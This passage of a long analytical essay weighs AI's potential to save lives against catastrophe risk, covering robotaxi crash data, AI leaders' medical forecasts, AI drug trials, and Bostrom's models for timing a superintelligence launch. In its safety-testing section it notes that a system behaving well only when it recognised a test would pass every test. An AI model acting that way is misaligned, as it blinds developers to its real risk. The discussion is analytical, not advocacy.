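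Kalra had feared this kind of backlash, but it ended one company rather than the industry. Waymo grew from 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. The IIHS team found 41 driverless Cruise crashes serious enough to report, but Cruise did not publish the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate, so nobody outside the company can say whether its cars were more dangerous overall than human drivers.

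Deployment has fallen far short of RAND's early scenario. In 2020, no company was selling consumers a car that could drive itself without supervision, and most of the growth since then has come from taxi fleets. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) estimates, by scaling up Waymo's mileage, that self-driving vehicles covered about 187 million miles in the United States in 2025. That is around 0.006% of the roughly 3.2 trillion miles Americans drive each year. Steady growth towards 80% over 40 years would have brought the share to 10% by 2025. At the IIHS rate, Waymo's cars could have avoided six fatal crashes at most.

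The forecast was too pessimistic about safety, however. The early cars in RAND's scenario were 10% safer than human drivers, while Waymo's had about two-thirds fewer crashes when there were still very few of them on the road. Companies also ran small fleets in a few places and expanded them as the evidence came in, an option that neither of RAND's scenarios includes. The record therefore doesn't test RAND's choice between selling mediocre cars to everyone and waiting for nearly perfect ones.

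### Why small fleets were informative

Waymo's cars drove 74,000 driverless miles in Phoenix in 2020 and 20.9 million there in 2024, according to Teoh and colleagues. A serious flaw in 2020 could have hurt only a few people. The cars also kept to streets the company had already mapped and stayed off motorways. Drug trials limit harm in much the same way, starting with a few dozen volunteers and moving on to thousands.

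People could also see the harm soon after it happened. Crashes take place in public, companies have to report them, and police records show how often human drivers crash in the same city. People could therefore measure injuries after tens of millions of miles, long before they could measure deaths.

Most importantly, companies and regulators could stop deployment. Cruise's cars were off the road within weeks of the accident. Claims Journal reports that Waymo recalled thousands of robotaxis in May 2026 because they might drive onto flooded roads, and nearly 3,900 in June because they might enter closed motorway construction zones and keep going. These actions don't help people the cars have already injured, but if the risk was underestimated, they keep the harm from growing as the fleet expands.

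Companies can still expand driverless fleets faster than the evidence supports. Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not hold for other companies or for places where Waymo has yet to operate, and no national rule requires companies to publish their mileage. Crash counts also miss some dangers, such as a car that causes a death by blocking an ambulance. In July 2026, the head of the federal road safety agency complained of a "clear pattern" of driverless cars getting in the way of emergency crews. Because the cars share software, a faulty update could affect every car at once, whereas a bad driver endangers people on only one road at a time. A fault that injures one person in a fleet of 3,900 could injure thousands in a fleet of millions before engineers fix it.

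## Estimating how many lives advanced AI would save, and how soon

Supporters of driverless cars can now point to crash records, but claims that advanced AI will save lives mostly concern systems not yet built and medicines not yet discovered. Some of these claims are forecasts that could turn out wrong, while others are too vague to test.

### What AI leaders have claimed

*The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023) makes the broadest claim. In a passage quoted by 404 Media, Andreessen calls the deaths that an AI slowdown would cause "a form of murder". His examples of deaths that AI can prevent include those from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire, according to TechSpot's *Marc Andreessen publishes manifesto*. He does not estimate how many lives AI would save or when.

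Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gives a much more careful forecast in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He imagines "powerful AI" that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, can work alone for weeks and runs as millions of copies. He thinks that within five to ten years of its arrival, medicine could advance as far as human scientists would have taken it in 50 to 100 years. That would mean preventing or treating nearly all natural infectious disease, cutting cancer deaths by 95% or more, preventing Alzheimer's and doubling the human lifespan to 150. Amodei calls these guesses, and the five to ten years begin only when powerful AI exists.

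His main reason is that a few discoveries drive most progress in biology, and that cleverer researchers could make them faster. Scientists knew about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR in the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize it could be used to edit genes. He infers that hundreds of similar discoveries are waiting. This is plausible, but it relies on hindsight, much like counting deaths from drug delays using only the drugs that worked. CRISPR looks overdue because we now know it worked, while the leads that looked just as good and went nowhere are mostly forgotten.

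In November 2026, Anthropic released a 42-minute video for investors ahead of its stock market listing. TechSpot's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei uses IPO pitch to promise AI will eliminate cancer* (2026) reports a timescale of a decade for ending cancer and Alzheimer's. The schedule in Amodei's essay would then require powerful AI by about 2031, or almost immediately if the work took the full ten years. Amodei had sounded more cautious in August, when he wrote that the promise to cure cancer had become a cliché that most people found deceptive (The New World, *OpenAI chief Sam Altman slaps down... OpenAI chief Sam Altman*, 2026). He also said the most accurate criticism of AI companies was that they had not yet delivered on their big promises (The Indian Express, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei defends AI warnings*, 2026).

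Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has become more modest in his predictions about curing disease. In 2025 he wrote that with ten gigawatts of computing power, AI could "maybe" work out how to cure cancer. By October 2026, he hoped that AI would identify a candidate treatment for one major disease within a couple of years, with testing and FDA review still to come (EconoTimes' *Sam Altman Hopes AI Will Produce Disease Treatment Candidate Within Years* (2026)). That month he also said the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits, though he would not accept "really catastrophic risk". The Daily Beast's *AI Boss Makes Terrifying Proclamation* reports that he had in mind harms such as hacking and scams. His argument therefore doesn't cover the risk of extinction, and he didn't claim it did.

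Demis Hassabis shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, an AI program that predicts the shapes of proteins, and now runs the drug design company Isomorphic Labs. He sums up its mission with the slogan "Solve All Disease", according to NDTV Profit's *Can AI Solve All Disease?* (2026). He also made a checkable forecast that drugs designed by the company would be in clinical trials by the end of 2025, and in January 2026 he moved the date to the end of 2026 (CNA's *Google-backed Isomorphic Labs delays clinical trial timeline* (2026)).

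Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day differs from these estimates because it is a count of people dying now. His forecast is that superintelligence, if it goes well, could cure all diseases and restore the old to youthful health.

All of these men except Bostrom run or fund AI companies. Investors are more likely to buy Anthropic's shares if they believe it will help to end cancer. Andreessen's firm and Google's parent company, Alphabet, were among the investors when Isomorphic Labs (2026) raised $5 billion in November. Amodei wrote in 2024 that AI companies can sound like propagandists when they dwell on the benefits. A financial interest is a reason to apply the correction for optimism that the British government requires of its own officials, though it doesn't make a forecast false.

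### From 62 million deaths to lives saved

At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year. To estimate how many of those deaths AI could prevent, multiply by three shares:

$$\text{deaths prevented per year} = 62 \text{ million} \times a \times b \times c$$

Here *a* is the share of deaths that medicine could prevent once the new treatments exist, *b* is the share of that improvement due to AI, and *c* is the share of patients the treatments reach.

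The first share must be below 100% if only medicine improves. Injuries and violence kill about 4.4 million people a year, according to the World Health Organization, and doctors cannot save everyone who is shot or drowns. Andreessen's examples of car crashes and friendly fire are not medical problems. Preventing a death may also add only a few years of life. Demographers, using the same kind of calculation as Bernoulli, have estimated that eliminating cancer would add only about three years to the average life in a rich country, because most people who die of cancer are old. Slowing ageing would add far more years.

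The second share depends on what researchers would have achieved without AI. Amodei says cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year. At that pace they would be 18% lower in ten years and 64% lower in 50. If AI cut them by 95% within ten years, it would account for 77 percentage points of the fall in year 10 but only 31 in year 50. The journalist Kelsey Piper expects much less from AI. In a 2026 debate described in Slow Boring's *Can AI Cure Cancer?*, she predicted that progress against cancer would continue at roughly the rate of the past 40 years. If researchers would have kept up that rate without AI, AI's share is close to zero.

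Many estimates are too generous about the third share. Amodei's argument that new medicines generally get used once they are developed is true of wealthy countries, but worldwide deaths from AIDS kept rising until 2004, even though combination drug therapy for HIV became available in 1996. Tuberculosis still kills more than a million people a year, decades after doctors learned to cure it with antibiotics.

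Margaret Kruk and colleagues estimated in *The Lancet* in 2018 that good healthcare could have prevented 8.6 million deaths in low- and middle-income countries in a single year. About 5 million of those people had received poor care, and the other 3.6 million had received none. That is about 24,000 deaths a day, or one in seven of Bostrom's 170,000. Preventing them requires money, trained staff and working clinics more than new discoveries. AI might help with some of that, for instance by advising nurses where there are no doctors, but the work can start before superintelligence exists.

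The table shows what different shares imply, using illustrative percentages. The third row shows roughly what would happen if Amodei were right about nearly everything.

| Assumption | Medicine could prevent | Owed to AI | Patients reached | Deaths prevented per year | Cost of a month's delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 20% | 25% | 40% | 1.2 million | 100,000 |
| Middle | 50% | 50% | 60% | 9.3 million | 770,000 |
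| Close to Amodei's vision | 90% | 90% | 80% | 40 million | 3.3 million |
| AI prevents every death | 100% | 100% | 100% | 62 million | 5.1 million |

The last column multiplies 170,000 deaths a day by 30 days and then by the three shares. A month's delay would lose 5.1 million lives only if AI would prevent every death, including accidents and murders, and nothing else would have prevented any of them. Someone who thinks each share is 50% should expect AI to prevent one death in eight, so a month's delay would lose about 640,000 lives. That is still an enormous loss, and the smaller estimate is no reason to ignore it.

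### When slow trials make a delay cheaper

New drugs need years of trials and distribution, and how much a short delay in building AI matters depends on when those years begin. Suppose AI could arrive in January 2030 and would eventually prevent 9.3 million deaths a year, as in the middle estimate. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the whole benefit begins on a single day. The table shows what happens if AI arrives a year late.

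| What holds up the benefit | Start if AI is on time | Start if AI is a year late | Deaths caused by the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | January 2030 | January 2031 | 9.3 million |
| Ten years of trials and distribution after AI arrives | January 2040 | January 2041 | 9.3 million |
| The same ten years, but clinics will not be ready until 2045 | January 2045 | January 2045 | 0 |
| The same ten years, but other researchers will have the treatments ready by July 2040 | January 2040 | July 2040 | 4.7 million |

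In the second row, the trials postpone the deaths from 2030 to 2040 without reducing their number. The decade that trials take is therefore not a reason to think a pause would cause few deaths.

In the third row, the delay causes no additional deaths because patients would have been waiting for the clinics anyway. Trials can hold up treatment in the same way. If hospitals can test 100 drugs a year and already have a backlog of equally promising ones, receiving new candidates a month late will not change what they test next. But if AI's drugs are much better than those in the backlog, hospitals should test them first, and the delay would then lead to more deaths. For the delay to cause no additional deaths, the clinics or trial sites must also be expanding on a schedule that doesn't depend on AI. If governments start building clinics only after the cures appear, a delay to AI delays the clinics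 too.

The fourth row shows the second share of the estimate in another form. Other research would have produced the same treatments six months later, which halves the loss.

A government could also make a pause less harmful by using the time to recruit trial sites, train staff and agree in advance what evidence regulators will want. The benefits would then come sooner after AI arrives, although the government could make the same preparations without a pause.

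### Medical results so far

Isomorphic Labs is one of the best-funded tests of whether AI can speed up medicine. Hassabis gave up the top job at Google DeepMind in August 2026, partly to spend more time on it, according to CzechCrunch's *Vede je jeden z otců AI a z Evropy chtějí změnit*. The company, founded in 2021, reported promising preclinical results against cancer and immune diseases in November 2026. It then announced a partnership with the drug maker Merck, but had yet to test a drug on people (WATTBA's *Nobelprijswinnaar Hassabis wil met AI alle ziektes uitbannen* (2026)).

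Other companies have got further. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a target in the body and to design rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years of diagnosis. In a randomised trial published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, 71 Chinese patients took either a placebo or one of three doses for 12 weeks. By the end, the 18 patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air than at the start, while the 17 on the placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. This is encouraging for a disease in which lungs rarely improve. But the trial's main purpose was to test safety, the groups were small, and some patients had to stop treatment because of liver problems or diarrhoea. Nobody knows yet whether the drug helps people live longer.

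Recursion, another AI drug company, dropped its drug for malformed blood vessels in the brain in May 2025. Early scans from the 62-patient trial had looked promising, but the improvement did not last in longer follow-up. A review published in 2024 found that 80–90% of drugs discovered with AI had passed the first phase of human trials, which mainly tests safety, compared with about 40% in the second phase, which looks for a benefit. The first rate is better than the industry's usual record, but the second is about the same and is based on only ten drugs. So AI may already be better at designing safe molecules without being better at choosing which biological process to target, which is the harder part of curing a disease.

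The best evidence in diagnosis comes from a Swedish trial of breast screening with more than 105,000 women. Two radiologists normally read each scan. In the AI group, software picked out the scans that needed two readings, and radiologists read the rest once. Screening detected 29% more cancers in the AI group, and radiologists had 44% less reading to do. In results published in 2026, 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women appeared between screenings in the AI group, compared with 1.76 in the ordinary group. That difference could easily be chance, but the results show that radiologists did less reading without missing many more cancers. The trial did not measure deaths, and finding more cancers is not always a benefit, because some would never have harmed the patient.

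General chatbots can help too. In 2025, OpenAI and the Kenyan clinic chain Penda Health published a study of almost 40,000 patient visits. Clinicians whose software warned them of possible mistakes made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than colleagues without it. The study found no clear difference in how patients said they felt afterwards, and OpenAI stood to gain from a positive result. Still, the software addressed poor care, which accounts for most of the deaths Kruk counted.

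In 2025, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used AI to design new antibiotics and then made 24 of the compounds. Seven killed bacteria selectively, and two of these worked in mice, one against drug-resistant gonorrhoea and the other against the hospital infection MRSA. Both still need years of human testing.

These results are not yet enough to determine how many lives AI has saved through medicine. They show that AI can speed up parts of the work, and they fit the modest estimate in the table better than the higher ones. However, they are weak evidence against Amodei's forecast, which concerns far more capable systems.

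### Whether adoption sets the pace

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change the world over decades because people and organisations are slow to adopt new technology. They treat inventing a method, building useful products with it, and getting people to use those products as separate stages. Electric power took about 40 years to transform factories because owners had to redesign the buildings and the way people worked in them. Adoption is slower still where mistakes can kill. Their example is a program for predicting sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection, that looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals and swamped doctors with false alarms.

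Even some people in the AI industry think promises of cures skip too many steps. The Indian Express reports that Fidji Simo, an adviser to OpenAI, complained in August 2026 that people often assume smarter models will lead directly to cures.

Amodei replies that AI will loosen these limits. He accepts that cells grow at a fixed speed and that some experiments must follow others, so he doubts that AI could deliver a century of progress in one year. But he thinks powerful AI would design the experiments, direct the laboratory robots and invent better ways of measuring. It might also build models of human biology accurate enough to replace some trials. Many trials are slow because the drugs barely work. In a typical trial, the number of patients needed is inversely proportional to the square of the drug's effect, so a drug that works three times as well needs about a ninth as many. Amodei points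 to the Covid vaccines, which regulators authorised within a year, and thinks a typical drug could also take about a year.

He is probably right about drugs that cure people who are already ill, since doctors would see the effect quickly, but prevention takes longer to test. Testing a pill that stops healthy 60-year-olds from getting Alzheimer's means waiting for enough people in the comparison group to develop it, however good the pill is. Covid vaccine trials avoided this delay because the disease was infecting huge numbers of people at the time.

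Treatments for ageing are harder still to test, because their effects take decades to appear. Amodei hopes for reliable biomarkers, measurements such as a blood test that would show within months whether a treatment was slowing ageing. But someone has to check that people whose biomarkers improve also live longer. Some heart drugs of the 1980s improved the measurement doctors were watching but made patients more likely to die. A very capable AI might understand the body well enough to avoid such mistakes, but regulators and patients would need a reason to trust it before they gave up the trials that detect them.

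### What narrower systems could supply

Slow Boring points out that people who talk about curing cancer with AI can mean different things. Hassabis means specialised tools such as AlphaFold that help scientists design drugs. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, describes a man who used ChatGPT to find the people and techniques to treat his dog's cancer. Amodei is relying on AI that builds better AI until it can solve almost anything.

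Only the last of these is a route to superintelligence. Driverless taxis and breast screening software already work without it, and specialised models may well produce useful antibiotics and cancer drugs, so a defender of superintelligence can't count those benefits in its favour. If AI of all kinds would prevent 9.3 million deaths a year, as in the middle estimate, and narrower systems would prevent 4 million of them, superintelligence would prevent the other 5.3 million. Delaying superintelligence alone by a month would then lead to about 440,000 deaths instead of 770,000.

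A slowdown might still affect both narrow and general AI, because they often depend on the same companies, chips and researchers. Some medical uses also rely on general AI, as the Kenyan clinics did. A rule that limited only the largest training runs would not affect most medical tools, while a ban on new data centres could delay many of them. Anyone proposing a slowdown should therefore specify which systems it covers, and anyone estimating the deaths it would cause should count only those that these systems would have prevented.

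The strongest case for needing superintelligence is ageing, which contributes to most of the deaths in Bostrom's figure and which no existing treatment has been shown to stop. Nobody knows how capable an AI would have to be to solve it. Bostrom allows that a specialised system or ordinary research might solve it first, though he thinks this is more likely if superintelligence is decades away. He doubts that AI just short of superintelligence would reduce deaths quickly, because new medicines need trials and time to reach patients. Medicines from a superintelligence would face the same delays unless it could shorten them, yet in his basic timing model death rates fall as soon as a launch succeeds.

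Bostrom also shows how much a treatment for ageing would weaken the case for hurrying. He considers a case in which people become confident that the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90% within five years, without superintelligence. If the risk of death fell by the same amount, waiting 50 years would expose people to five years at today's risk and 45 years at a tenth of it, equivalent to 9.5 years at today's risk. Most people alive today could expect to survive the wait, and researchers could use the time to make superintelligence safer.

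## Calculating when superintelligence would be worth its risk to people now alive

Bostrom builds his case on the fact that, without a treatment for ageing, nearly everyone now alive will die within a century whatever AI companies do. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want governments to ban the development of superintelligence, called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom answers that one could equally say that if nobody builds it, everyone dies.

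### The comparison with surgery

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to heart surgery. Several writers have compared it to Russian roulette, but someone who declines to play roulette is no worse off, while a patient who declines surgery still has heart disease. The patient has to consider how much risk to accept, how much to value distant years, whether a better surgeon will soon be available and how good life would be after the operation, and Bostrom assigns a number to each of these in his models.

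The argument is hard to dismiss because people now alive have about 40 years left on average, and a superintelligence that worked as intended might give them centuries of healthy life. On the person-affecting view, they would be risking those 40 years for a chance at many times more. Anyone who calls a 10% chance of extinction intolerable has to explain why a patient with a fatal disease should refuse an operation that 90% of patients survive.

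Bostrom also thinks several of his assumptions favour his opponents. He leaves out the possibility that superintelligence could prevent accidents and infections as well as ageing, or let people copy their minds onto computers. His basic model assumes that every failure kills everyone, although some people might survive a superintelligence that escaped human control.

The comparison is less convincing about urgency. His heart patient expects to live for only a few more months, while the average person has decades in which to look for a better surgeon. Surgeons also know how many of their earlier patients died. In some ways humanity is more like the healthy child in Bernoulli's calculation, who could run a concentrated risk now or a smaller one every year, except that Bernoulli had hospital records to tell him how dangerous inoculation was. (A patient also decides only for himself, which nobody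 launching a superintelligence would be doing.)

### Launching now or never

The simplest model allows two choices, launching immediately or never launching. Bostrom gets his 40 years by subtracting the median age, a little over 30, from worldwide life expectancy at birth, about 73, and rounding. He assumes that after a successful launch everyone would have the death rate of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, about 0.07% a year. If that rate never rose with age, people would live another 1,400 years on average.

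Let *x* be the probability that the launch kills everyone. Launching raises life expectancy if

$$(1-x)\times 1{,}400 > 40, \quad\text{so}\quad x < 1-\frac{40}{1{,}400}\approx 97.1\%$$

Bernoulli used the same method to find the highest acceptable risk of inoculation, and got 10.6%. The threshold for superintelligence is much higher because the benefit is much larger. Bernoulli calculated from a life table that inoculation added about three years to the average life, whereas the extra 1,360 years from superintelligence come from an assumption about what it could do.

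If success added only 20 years, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or 33.3%. If it added three years, roughly what demographers expect from eliminating cancer, the threshold would be 7%. The threshold also rises if success improves the quality of life. In the 20-year case, doubling the quality of each year would raise it from 33.3% to 66.7%.

The argument can justify a high risk even if a 1,400-year lifespan is unlikely. Suppose success has a one-in-ten chance of giving people 1,400 years and otherwise gives them 60. The average is 194 years, so the threshold is still 79%. But most of that average comes from the unlikely case, which is the kind of gamble d'Alembert distrusted. The threshold falls to 41% for a person who values a lifespan by the square root of its length. The same person would accept a risk of up to 83% if a successful launch were certain to give them 1,400 years, so risk aversion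 lowers the threshold much more when the long life is doubtful.

The model also assumes that death is the worst possible result. One reader of Bostrom's forum post objected that AI could make life worse than death, for instance by letting a few powerful people keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If failure meant 1,400 years of life as bad as the 1,400 years after success would be good, the highest acceptable risk of failure would fall from 97% to 49%.

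In the PDF of the paper, Bostrom calls it "clear" that people would live longer on average if superintelligence came reasonably soon, but in the version he posted on a forum he calls this "plausible". "Plausible" is the better word, because the result depends on a benefit nobody has demonstrated. The 97% figure also comes only from a comparison with never launching, like the doctor's comparison with sending every patient home.

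### How long to wait

The next model lets people wait while researchers make the launch safer. It uses these quantities:

- *m*₀ is the mortality hazard before the launch, 1/40 or 2.5% a year.
- *m*₁ is the hazard after a successful launch, 1/1,400 or about 0.07% a year.
- *p*₀ is the catastrophe probability if the launch happens today.
- *r* is the rate of safety progress. If the catastrophe probability falls by a fraction *g* each year, *r* = −ln(1 − *g*), so a fall of 10% a year gives an *r* of about 0.105.
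- *t* is the number of years people wait, and *t*\* is the best wait.

After *t* years, the catastrophe probability *p* has fallen to *p*₀*e*^(−*rt*). Consider whether to wait a little longer. Per year of waiting, people gain a year of ordinary life, and the lower risk is worth *rp* × 1/*m*₁ years to them. Against this, they have a chance *m*₀ of dying before the launch and losing the (1 − *p*)/*m*₁ years that it offered on average. Waiting stops being worthwhile when the gain equals the loss:

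$$1+\frac{rp}{m_1}=\frac{m_0(1-p)}{m_1}, \quad\text{so}\quad p=\frac{m_0-m_1}{m_0+r}$$

Setting *p* equal to *p*₀*e*^(−*rt*) and solving for *t* gives Bostrom's rule:

$$t^*=\frac{1}{r}\ln\left[\frac{p_0(m_0+r)}{m_0-m_1}\right]$$

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best time to launch is now. With an initial risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the calculation is

$$t^*=\frac{1}{0.1054}\ln\left[\frac{0.2\times 0.1304}{0.0243}\right]\approx 0.67\text{ years}$$

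or 8.1 months, by which time the risk is 18.6%. The choice is nearly a tie. Launching at once gives an average of 1,120 more years of life, and waiting 8.1 months adds less than one year to that. Bostrom himself advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers.

In the model, the optimal wait is longest when safety research progresses at a moderate speed. If the initial risk is 50% and never falls, waiting achieves nothing, so the best choice is to launch immediately. The optimal wait is 9.4 years if the risk falls by 10% a year, but only 1.7 years if it falls by 90% a year, because researchers then finish most of the work quickly.

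### How preferences change the answer

The rule values the thousandth year of life as much as the coming year. Bostrom relaxes this assumption in stages, and the table shows the effect when the initial risk is 50% and falls by only 1% a year. Each row keeps the changes made in the rows above it. The middle column gives the highest risk worth accepting if the alternative is never launching, calculated from his assumptions.

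| Version of the model | Highest acceptable risk | Best time to launch |
|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | 97% | At once |
| Future years discounted by 3% a year | 44% | After 29.1 years |
| Life after launch twice as good | 72% | At once |
| Risk aversion added | 61% | After 4.4 years |

Discounting has a large effect because it reduces the value of a longer life. At 3% a year, a year of life 23 years from now counts half as much as one today. The 1,400 years are then worth 32.6 undiscounted years, and the 40 years are worth 18.2. Because 32.6 is less than twice 18.2, a 50% risk of extinction is too high, and people should wait until the risk has fallen to about 37%. Doubling the quality of later life doubles its value and makes the 50% risk worth taking again. If later life is good enough, discounting can favour an earlier launch, because impatient people want the better life sooner.

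Bostrom uses a typical value for risk aversion from studies of how people choose between different lengths of life. At that value, someone with 40 years left would accept a gamble with equal chances of immediate death and just over 102 more years of life. Many people would surely refuse. His higher value for risk aversion lengthens the wait in the last row from 4.4 to 7.1 years, but it also comes from choices about ordinary lifespans, and nobody knows whether it applies to lives of 1,400 years.

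The recommended wait varies much less in some cases. With an initial risk of 20% that halves every year, the recommended waits in the four versions are 2.6, 2.6, 1.9 and 2.3 years. The wait varies most when safety progress is slow, because small changes in what people value can then shift it between decades and zero.

### Pausing once the system exists

So far the model has assumed that people could launch superintelligence today and that safety research proceeds at a steady pace. A later version divides the future into a first phase, before anyone has built a system ready to launch, and a second phase, in which developers have the system but delay launching it. Bostrom expects safety research to speed up at the start of the second phase, because researchers could study the actual system and use it in their work, and then to slow as they run out of easy improvements.

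In one of his eight scenarios, the first phase lasts five years and the risk falls by 10% a year. Once the system exists, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for 3.6 months, then by 25% over the next year, 10% a year for five years and 2% a year after that. If the risk starts at 20%, it is 11.8% when the system is ready. The best pause is 3.6 months, which lowers it to 8.2%. If the risk starts at 50%, the best pause is 1.3 years and the risk at launch is 15.4%.

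Pauses of 3.6 months, 1.3 years and 6.3 years recur in his results because he assumes that progress slows at those points. The model therefore gives a good reason to pause while researchers are learning quickly, but a company can't use it to work out how long that period will last.

Bostrom also considers what people should do if they could shorten the first phase. In the same scenario, with a 20% initial risk, they should skip that phase and then pause for 1.3 years. They would launch four years earlier than in the original plan, at a risk of 10.5% instead of 8.2%. Bostrom's slogan for this policy is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The policy depends on safety research going faster once the system exists, and on the developers pausing at that point.

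His last addition is safety testing. The developers don't know how dangerous their system is, so they test it each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth. A system with a 30% chance of causing catastrophe has a 30% chance of failing each test. Suppose a system is equally likely to carry a risk of 5% or 80%, so the developers' estimate of the risk starts at 42.5%. After one pass, they should lower their estimate to about 18%, and after one failure they should raise it to about 76%.

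Tests can lengthen or shorten the wait. In a scenario where the system already exists and later progress is slow, they lengthen the average pause from 3.9 to 5.1 years and lower the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. With faster later progress, they shorten the pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raise the risk from 15.4% to 16.9%, because developers no longer hold back systems that look safe. Testing is useful in both cases but, as Bostrom stresses, only if developers act on the results. The tests must also be accurate, because a system that behaved well only when it recognised a test would pass every time, and each pass would make its developers more confident.

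### Too many deaths in the model

A 2.5% annual risk of death gives the right average lifespan but far too many early deaths. Applied to a world population of about 8.3 billion, it implies 208 million deaths a year, or nearly 570,000 a day. The actual number, which Bostrom cites, is 170,000 a day, or about 0.75% of the population each year.

The two figures differ because the risk of dying rises steeply with age. Most people are young or middle-aged and very unlikely to die this year. A model that assumes a constant hazard places many of their later deaths in the next few years, which makes waiting look more dangerous than it is.

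Putting 0.75% into the same timing rule, and changing nothing else, gives

$$t^*=\frac{1}{0.1054}\ln\left[\frac{0.2\times 0.1129}{0.0068}\right]\approx 11.4\text{ years}$$

instead of 8.1 months. This is an upper bound, because the people now alive will die at a faster rate as they age. If their death rate starts at 0.75% and climbs by about 3.8% a year, their average remaining life is still about 40 years, which matches both facts. The best wait is then a little over eight years. It also stops being a near tie, since waiting raises average remaining life from 1,120 to about 1,200 years.

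The correction has less effect in some of the other versions. The table applies it to the same case, an initial risk of 20% falling by 10% a year. As before, each row includes the changes in the rows above it. The last column gives upper bounds.

| Version of the model | Best wait at 2.5% a year | Best wait at 0.75% a year |
|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | 8.1 months | 11.4 years |
| Future years discounted by 3% a year | 2.6 years | 13.6 years |
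| Life after launch twice as good | None | 2.4 years |
| Risk aversion added | 1.1 years | 4.8 years |

The 97% threshold doesn't change, because it depends on how long people have left on average, not on how their deaths are spread over time. But the advice to hurry through the first phase becomes doubtful. With a five-year first phase, skipping it and then pausing for 1.3 years leaves a risk of 10.5%, while completing it and then pausing for the same time leaves 6.2%. Nearly 12% of people would die during the extra five years at the model's death rate, but under 4% would at the current rate. Counting only lives, hurrying is much better at the model's rate and slightly worse at the current one.

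Bostrom doesn't reconcile the 2.5% annual hazard with the 170,000 deaths a day in his appendices. He tests what happens if the hazard doubles or falls to 0.07% once the system exists, but he starts from 2.5% both times. A forum reader re-ran the model with the same hazard and found that a wait of 14.3 years in Bostrom's results was a misprint for about 31.4. Bostrom derives the 2.5% from life expectancy alone. Wars and engineered pandemics, which a defender might cite to explain the higher figure, would have to kill an average of 1.75% of humanity every year to make up the difference.

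### The break-even in lives

People who distrust forecasts of 1,400-year lives can compare deaths directly. Let *N* be the number of people alive, *D* the number who will die during a year's wait, and *p* and *p′* the catastrophe probability before and after it. Make the assumption most favourable to speed, that a successful launch stops every death immediately. Launching now then kills *pN* people on average. Waiting a year kills *D* + *p′*(*N* − *D*), because those who die during the wait can't die again in a catastrophe. Waiting is better if

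$$p-p' > \frac{D}{N}(1-p')$$

At the current death rate, *D*/*N* is about 0.75%, so waiting a year saves lives if it cuts the probability of catastrophe by more than about 0.75 percentage points, for example from 10% to 9.2%. The threshold is about 0.06 points for a month's wait and about 0.002 points, or one in 49,000, for a day's.

The required cut is smaller if AI would prevent only some deaths, because a delay then costs less while extinction still kills everyone. These are the estimates of preventable deaths from the discussion of AI and medicine:

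| What AI would achieve | Deaths caused by a year's delay | Cut in risk that justifies the year |
|---|---|---|
| Modest | 1.2 million | 0.01 points |
| Middle | 9.3 million | 0.11 points |
| Close to Amodei's vision | 40 million | 0.48 points |
| An end to all deaths | 62 million | 0.75 points |

Even on the last row, someone who puts the risk at 20% should favour waiting if a year of safety work would remove more than about a twenty-seventh of that risk. At 1%, the year would have to remove three-quarters of the risk, so someone with that estimate has a good reason to hurry if AI really would end all deaths. Because the answer depends so much on the estimated risk, people with similar values can disagree strongly about speed.

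A delay makes superintelligence safer only if researchers use the time, and a badly designed pause might waste it or add dangers of its own. The case for a delay therefore depends on what work it would make possible and how much risk that work would remove. If future generations are counted as well, a smaller reduction in risk would be enough to justify the delay.

### Longer lives without superintelligence

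One commenter on Bostrom's forum post complained that he models safety progress in great detail but never estimates how likely medicine is to extend life without superintelligence. This is a fair criticism. He does consider a case in which death rates fall to 0.07% a year as soon as a launch becomes possible. In the scenario with a five-year first phase and an initial risk of 50%, this lengthens the best pause from 1.3 to 6.1 years. But he gives the case no probability, so it doesn't affect his main results.

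The launch-or-never threshold is lower if ordinary medicine might conquer ageing without superintelligence. As a rough calculation, suppose a medical breakthrough in 20 years would give people 1,400 years of life, and four-fifths of those now alive would live to see it. With that breakthrough, never launching superintelligence would give people an average of about 1,140 more years instead of 40. If the breakthrough has a 10% chance of happening, the threshold falls from 97% to 89%. If it has a 50% chance, the threshold falls to 58%. Anyone who thinks superintelligence could conquer ageing because the problem is solvable should give at least some weight to the possibility that human scientists will solve it with narrower tools.

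In a reply that appears to be his, Bostrom agrees that progress in longevity medicine would be a good way to make a longer wait worthwhile, though he notes that it has been slow. He says the same of cryonics, which preserves people at very low temperatures after death in the hope that future doctors can revive them. He thinks there is a reasonable chance that present methods already preserve enough for revival, but hardly anyone uses them. If these methods work, some deaths during a delay would not be permanent, so waiting would do less harm.

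### Nobody has measured the catastrophe probability

Bostrom's tables cover catastrophe probabilities from 1% to 99%. He admits that some of these may be unrealistically extreme, but he doesn't say which probability is right. No one has launched a superintelligence yet, so there is no past failure rate to measure, and every estimate rests on arguments about how such a system would behave.

Informed people disagree widely about how likely superintelligence is to cause disaster. Yudkowsky and Soares think it is almost certain. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, between 38% and 51%, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. The survey asked about advanced AI in general, so its results don't measure how dangerous a launch would be today or how much safer another year of research would make it.

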